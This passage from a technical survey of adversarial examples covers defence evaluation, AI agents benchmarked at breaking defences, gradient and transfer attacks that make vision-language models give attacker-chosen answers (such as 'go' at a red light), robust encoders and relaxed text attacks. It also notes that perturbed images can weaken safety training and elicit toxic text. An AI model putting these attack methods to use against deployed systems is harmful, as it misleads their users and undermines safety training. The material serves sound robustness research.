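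| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Makes the predictions for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Makes the image look unperturbed to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure that a second network expects in natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Four of the nine defenses weakened a network that was already robust. Removing noise with a generative model improved an ordinary network's robustness, but less than adversarial training does, and it took much more computation to run.

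Substituting a simpler function in the backward pass can itself make a defence look more robust than it is. The designers of the noise-removal defence tested it by replacing it with the identity function in the backward pass, although every step of the defence was differentiable. Croce and colleagues instead backpropagated through the real computation, averaging over 200 random draws, and their attack reduced accuracy to half the published figure.

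Croce and colleagues also found a mistake in how researchers had tested transfer. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network, so researchers who computed perturbations on a robust network and then tried them on a defended version were testing mostly unaltered images. For one defence, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when they transferred the highest-loss perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the first network.

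### Whether a network can hide its gradient and still learn

Katzir and Elovici argued that blocking targeted attacks would destroy a network's ability to learn, because the attacks and learning use the same gradient. If that were right, it would explain why so many defences fail.

Training a network's weights does not use the input gradient, which takes one more backward step to compute. A network that rounds its inputs can therefore train all its weights normally while its input gradient is zero. Networks that used thermometer encoding, for example, learned to classify images although no gradient passed through the encoding.

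Their experiments are also weaker evidence about targeted attacks than they seem. They studied a distilled network with two classes of digit, which resisted FGSM but not its targeted version. With two classes, the two attacks take the same step in exact arithmetic, so the difference must come from rounding, which erases one gradient and preserves the other. The Jacobian saliency map attack, which is targeted but also relies on the gradient for the true class, failed against distillation too.

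Katzir and Elovici suggest that researchers train a network first and then impede its ability to learn. Similarly, several of the defences in this section leave a trained network unchanged but make its input gradient useless. Attackers got around them by substituting another gradient, borrowing one from a similar network or using none at all, because hiding the gradient does not move the decision boundary away from the images.

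### Robust accuracy on a common scale

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate. To keep the results reliable, it excludes networks with zero input gradients, random components or optimisation during classification. The anti-adversary layer is in the last category.

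In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the most robust CIFAR-10 network kept 59.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, down from 89.7% on unaltered images. The only ImageNet network they tested in ℓ∞ kept 27.6% at 4/255, down from 63.4%. Two years later, Croce and colleagues measured 63.0% for a RobustBench network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. These figures are early reference points for the leaderboard, not its current records.

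The most robust networks in the 2020 comparison all used variations of adversarial training, and the best two also used additional training data. Several networks with higher published accuracies turned out to be less robust than the original PGD-trained network from 2017.

### Whether AI agents can do the testing

Language models might design the attacks when a standard test is not enough and experts are scarce. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to perturb 1,000 images to attack each one. Of these, 24 came from a self-study course that presents published ideas in clean, simple code, and the other 51 were research code from 46 papers. The team had found 211 suitable papers with public code but could not get most of the programs to run, even after several hours of work.

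The agents worked in four stages: run the defended network, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend that step to PGD. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its normal level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 research defences, though a figure caption in the paper says 9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defeated 13 exercises and 11 research defences.

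The number of research defences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage shows where it had difficulty:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| FGSM | 13 |
| PGD | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No model succeeded on any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. Other failures concerned the gradient. In one case, the agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the input pixels, which was useless as a direction. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that PGD could not follow, the model never found the right fix.

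The success rates understate the agents' ability because some of the defences are truly robust. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, from 84.9% to 53.1%. That is still more than half, so even the best known attack would count as a failure. The same probably applies to the two anti-adversary entries, which no agent defeated. Their accuracies on unaltered images, 84.9% and 88.5%, are typical of adversarially trained networks. The lowest accuracy any agent reached was 65.3% on one and 83.7% on the other.

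The later, published version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 defeated 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences, and the strongest combination of agents defeated 87% and 37%. In the first version, the best single model defeated 21% of the research defences. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better, although some of the published attacks on these defences may be in their training data. In the first version, giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack did not noticeably help it.

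## Vision-language models and text, 2021 to 2026

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question or instruction, and answers in words. An attacker can train a δ in front of such a model in the same way, but has to define the loss over words instead of classes.

### From pixels to words and back

Most of these models join two networks that were trained separately, an image encoder and a language model. They answer a question about an image as follows:

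1. The image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. A projection layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each one.
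4. The language model processes the image vectors and the text vectors as one sequence. Its output is a logit for every token in its vocabulary.
5. The model picks a token, often the one with the largest logit, adds it to the sequence and repeats step 4 until the answer is complete.

PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, combines the SigLIP image encoder with the Gemma 2 language model. LLaVA, which researchers often use to test defences, combines the CLIP image encoder with the Vicuna language model.

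Every operation between the pixels and the logits has a usable derivative, so backpropagation can run from a word's logit back through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to δ. All the weights and the embeddings of the question stay fixed. Picking a token in step 5 has no useful derivative, but none is needed because the attacker supplies the tokens of the desired answer.

If the answer is a single word, the loss can be a difference between two token logits. For a longer target text with tokens y₁ to y_T, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give the usual loss, which is also the one that trains these models:

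L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}, x + δ, p).

Here p is the question, and each term is the cross-entropy loss for one token, given the correct tokens before it. The attacker lowers this sum for the desired text or raises it for the correct answer. Suppose a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 3.10, and the probability of the whole text is 0.045. Most of the gradient comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. If the model always picks the token with the largest logit, it writes the target exactly when every target token has the largest logit at its position, so one δ must produce ten positive margins for a ten-token target.

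### Turning "stop" into "go"

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* worked through the one-word case on PaliGemma 2. The image showed a red traffic light, and the question was always "should I stop or go?" The unaltered image produced the answer "stop". NVIDIA trained a perturbation over the whole image with projected gradient descent, using the loss

L = z_stop − z_go.

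This is the negative of the margin for "go". Unlike the Carlini–Wagner loss, it has no point at which it levels off, so the attack keeps widening the margin after the answer has changed. NVIDIA published the logits at every fourth step:

| Step | "Stop" logit | "Go" logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | −4.2 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | −6.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 | −7.8 |
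| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | −8.1 |

At step 4, "stop" was still about 3.7 times as likely as "go". By step 20, "go" was more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". About four-fifths of this change came from lowering the "stop" logit, and the "go" logit hardly moved after step 8. Lowering the "stop" logit reduces the loss as much as raising the "go" logit by the same amount, so the image evidently gave the model strong cues for "stop" that were easy to remove.

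As in the targeted attack on the pig photograph, a third output could in principle have become more likely than both "stop" and "go". NVIDIA deliberately produced such an output by replacing "go" with "eject" in the loss, and the model answered "eject". In effect, the model has as many classes as its vocabulary has tokens. A developer whose software handles "stop" and "go" may not have planned for other answers, and NVIDIA recommends checking how the rest of a system handles unexpected ones.

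NVIDIA also trained a patch, starting from a white square placed on the picture. The patch worked only when it was positioned to the exact pixel, and NVIDIA considered it unlikely to work as a printed sticker. Changes in lighting, shadows and camera noise could also defeat it. The suggested remedy is expectation over transformation, the training method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Exact placement may be less of an obstacle on a computer screen, where an attacker might control a banner advertisement in a page that an AI agent reads from screenshots. If no person looks at the screen, the patch does not need to be subtle.

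The post gives no perturbation budget or step size, so its result cannot be compared with attacks that use a budget of 8/255. The experiment used one image and one open model, which is enough to show that the gradient reaches the pixels through both networks and can select a word the developer never intended, but not enough to estimate a success rate. It also used the same question for training and testing, so it does not show whether the altered image would still work if someone asked "is it safe to drive on?"

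### Attacking only the image encoder

An attacker can train δ without using the language model. *VEAttack* (2025) trains δ to minimize the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for the altered image and those for the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The training needs no question, answer or label, but δ must start at random values, because at δ = 0 the similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. The attack reduced performance by 94.5% on image captioning and by 75.7% on answering questions about images.

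The language model receives only the encoder's vectors and never the pixels. If those vectors describe the wrong scene, it has no other evidence about the picture. A targeted version uses a second image x_t that shows what the attacker wants the model to describe, and maximises

cos(f(x + δ), f(x_t)),

where f is the encoder. Companies do not publish the encoders in their commercial models, but several strong encoders are open. Attackers can compute δ on those and hope that it transfers.

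### Transfer to closed models

Early attacks mostly failed on recent commercial models. In tests reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, perturbations computed on a single CLIP encoder succeeded at most 3% of the time. Later attacks use several encoders and match random crops of the altered image to crops of the target image, so that the perturbation δ depends less on any one network.

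The paper found that cropping makes the gradient very unstable. Two successive crops could share most of their pixels and still give gradients almost at right angles to each other. Many current encoders cut the image along a fixed grid, so a shift of a few pixels changes which pixels fall in the same patch, and with them the gradient. The same sensitivity may be one reason why NVIDIA's patch needed exact placement. The paper's own attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. If a crop's gradient is a shared direction plus an error of variance σ², and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

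σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ².

With ten crops and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to a tenth. Expectation over transformation relies on the same kind of averaging.

The main test used 100 pairs of original and target images, four open CLIP encoders, 300 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. GPT-6.1 Sol scored how well each answer matched the target, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. A stricter measure counted how many human-chosen keywords describing the target image appeared in the answer.

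| Closed model | Success by score | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

The rates therefore depend heavily on how success is defined. Adding two more open networks to the four encoders raised the rates in the first column to 73%, 75% and 99%. Another table in the paper gives 69% for both GPT-6 models at the same step size, so differences of less than about ten points between attacks mean little. GPT-6.1 Sol was both a judge and one of the models under attack.

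An attack's success depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the method. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs for the GPT-6 models, and at 4/255 no attack exceeded 20%. A change of 16 grey levels is large for an attack meant to go unnoticed, since the volunteers who looked at altered face photographs did better than chance when the change was only 8 levels.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of pairs for the older GPT-4o, well above its rate for GPT-6 Astra, but it succeeded on only 67% for Claude 3.7, compared with 97% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different model judged the older results, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

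In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,000 pairs, three CLIP encoders, the same budget and a stricter threshold of 0.5. Their attack smooths the input gradient before each step. This removes much of the fine detail, which tends to be specific to one encoder, and keeps the broad patterns that encoders share. The attack succeeded on 44.5% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. With only one encoder, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%.

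They also tested versions of these three models that reason at length before answering. The attack's success rates were 46.1%, 74.0% and 51.0%, almost the same as without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack has already corrupted the visual evidence before the reasoning begins. This fits an example from the M-Attack-V2 tests, where outputs from the reasoning model o3 sometimes mentioned strange artefacts in an altered image, but the final answer still described the attacker's target.

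Another approach is to choose which parts of the image to change most. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover parts of the image one at a time and record how a vision-language model's written answers change. They then limit each pixel's change to ε times a number between 0 and 1, which is highest where covering the image affected the answers most. They still compute the perturbation itself from gradients on open networks. When the answers came from an open model, the attack required no prior queries to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded against them up to 93% of the time. When the answers came from the model under attack, the best rate was 97%. Both figures are the highest of several results, so they are a poorer guide to a typical attack than an average would be.

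*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports much lower success rates, up to 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini at a budget of 16. Its attack disrupts the link between image and text without aiming for a particular description. Because the attacks differ in their aims, images and definitions of success, their success rates, which range from 20% to 97%, can't be used to rank the closed models. The results do show that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect it from perturbations of this size.

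### Image encoders trained to resist attack

Since the perturbation does most of its damage in the encoder, several defences retrain only that part. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. A defender can fine-tune its image encoder so that the vector for an attacked image stays close to the vector that the original encoder F₀ gave for the clean one:

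minimise over θ the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖² ].

This is adversarial training with vectors in place of labels. The new encoder produces outputs similar to the original's, so it can replace the original in an existing model without retraining the language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's encoder once for use in LLaVA on classification, captioning and question answering, which takes far less computation than a separate defence for each task.

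Many fine-tuning methods compute their adversarial images from a set of labelled photographs, although CLIP originally learned from captions. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), this mismatch weakens the encoder's general abilities and limits how far its robustness carries over to other tasks.

Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to the original vectors also limits how robust an encoder can become. Instead, they took large encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on images and captions from the web, connected them to a language model, and trained the combination in LLaVA's usual way. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) shows examples of images attacked at 8/255 for which the model still wrote captions such as "Two ducks swimming in a lake."

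Under strong attacks, the new models scored an average of 28 points higher than models with fine-tuned encoders simply swapped in on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Their accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher. Size alone did not explain the gain, and encoders that had learned robustness only from ImageNet labels transferred less well than those trained on images with captions.

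Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the complete model, which updates the projection layer and the language model on attacked images. With a robust encoder, this added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in accuracy. With the standard CLIP encoder, it made the model worse on both attacked and ordinary images. This is probably because an attack can make a fragile encoder produce the vectors of a different scene, and later layers cannot learn to recover the original scene from vectors that contain no trace of it.

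Another defence, which takes less compute, applies strong random transformations to each image before the model sees it. This raised the scores of ordinary models under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust ones. The attacker in this test knew the weights but did not know about the transformations. Athalye and colleagues defeated a similar defence for classifiers by averaging gradients over random draws, so the result may not hold against an attacker who expects the transformations.

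Altered images can also weaken a model's safety training and lead it to produce toxic text. Models with Malik and colleagues' robust encoders produced toxic text much less often in response to such images.

Small changes to text can also mislead CLIP's text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trained the encoder to resist changes of a few characters. On AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, accuracy under attacks that change one character rose from 44.5% to 63.3%.

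### Why gradients work less well on text

A token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can; it can only be replaced by another entry in the vocabulary. A program can compute the gradient with respect to a word's embedding and move the embedding along it, as it would a pixel. But the resulting vector usually matches no word, and the nearest real word may be too far away to have the same effect. Rounding an image to whole grey levels causes a similar problem, but the gaps between allowed values are much larger for text.

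A common way around this is continuous relaxation, which replaces the choice of one word with a set of probabilities. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, train a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns row i into probabilities π_ij, and the network receives a weighted average of all the embeddings:

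e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij e(j),

where e(j) is the embedding of token j. Θ is the adjustment layer here. Backpropagation can train it because a small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the average. At the start, the entry for each original token is 12 or 15 and all others are 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%.

A mixture of words can fool a network that no single word would fool. Suppose each embedding is one number e, the only two words available have embeddings −1 and 1, and the target's margin is

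m = 0.5 − |e|.

An equal mixture has e = 0 and a margin of 0.5, so the attack seems to succeed, but it fails with either real word, which gives a margin of −0.5. This cannot happen if the margin is linear in e, because a mixture's margin is then an average of its words' margins and cannot exceed the largest of them. As with repeated gradient steps, the difficulty comes from the network's nonlinearity.

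Guo and colleagues reduce the gap by adding random noise g_ij to the table during training and dividing by a temperature T, as in defensive distillation:

π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T).

This is known as the Gumbel-softmax. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 after the noise, the first gets 73% of the weight at temperature T = 1 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. At a low temperature, the network therefore receives inputs close to real text, and the table still has a gradient. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) had already used the same relaxation to run a form of projected gradient descent on text, though the attack needed no projection because its table could hold any real numbers.

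Norms are of little use for limiting changes to text, because adding the word "not" changes only one token but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Guo and colleagues instead add two penalties to a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's. One penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other penalises text whose meaning is far from the original's, as measured using a network's internal vectors.

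After training, they return to real words by drawing a token at each position according to the probabilities. They draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first success, because some texts fail to fool the network even when the training loss is low. On 1,000 AG News stories, this reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, from 95.1% to 2.5%. Because one successful text per story is enough, this figure does not measure how much a single draw loses compared with the mixture. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) also draws until a text harms the translation enough.

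Attacking a model other than the one used to train the table takes more draws. Guo and colleagues trained the table on the language model GPT-2 and tried the resulting texts on BERT. They allowed up to 1,000 draws for each story and needed 107 on average. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8%.

Tokens can also change when a program converts them to text and back. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form the word "juicy", which the program may then split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and seldom undid an attack, and the published accuracies already account for it.

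The penalties do not always preserve the meaning. In one published success, the network's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should stay below official limits where these exist. The attack replaced "no" with "varying" in the second sentence's statement about an assigned maximum, and the network's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. Most readers would also no longer call the two sentences contradictory, so the attack changed the right answer as well as the network's, as happened with the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.
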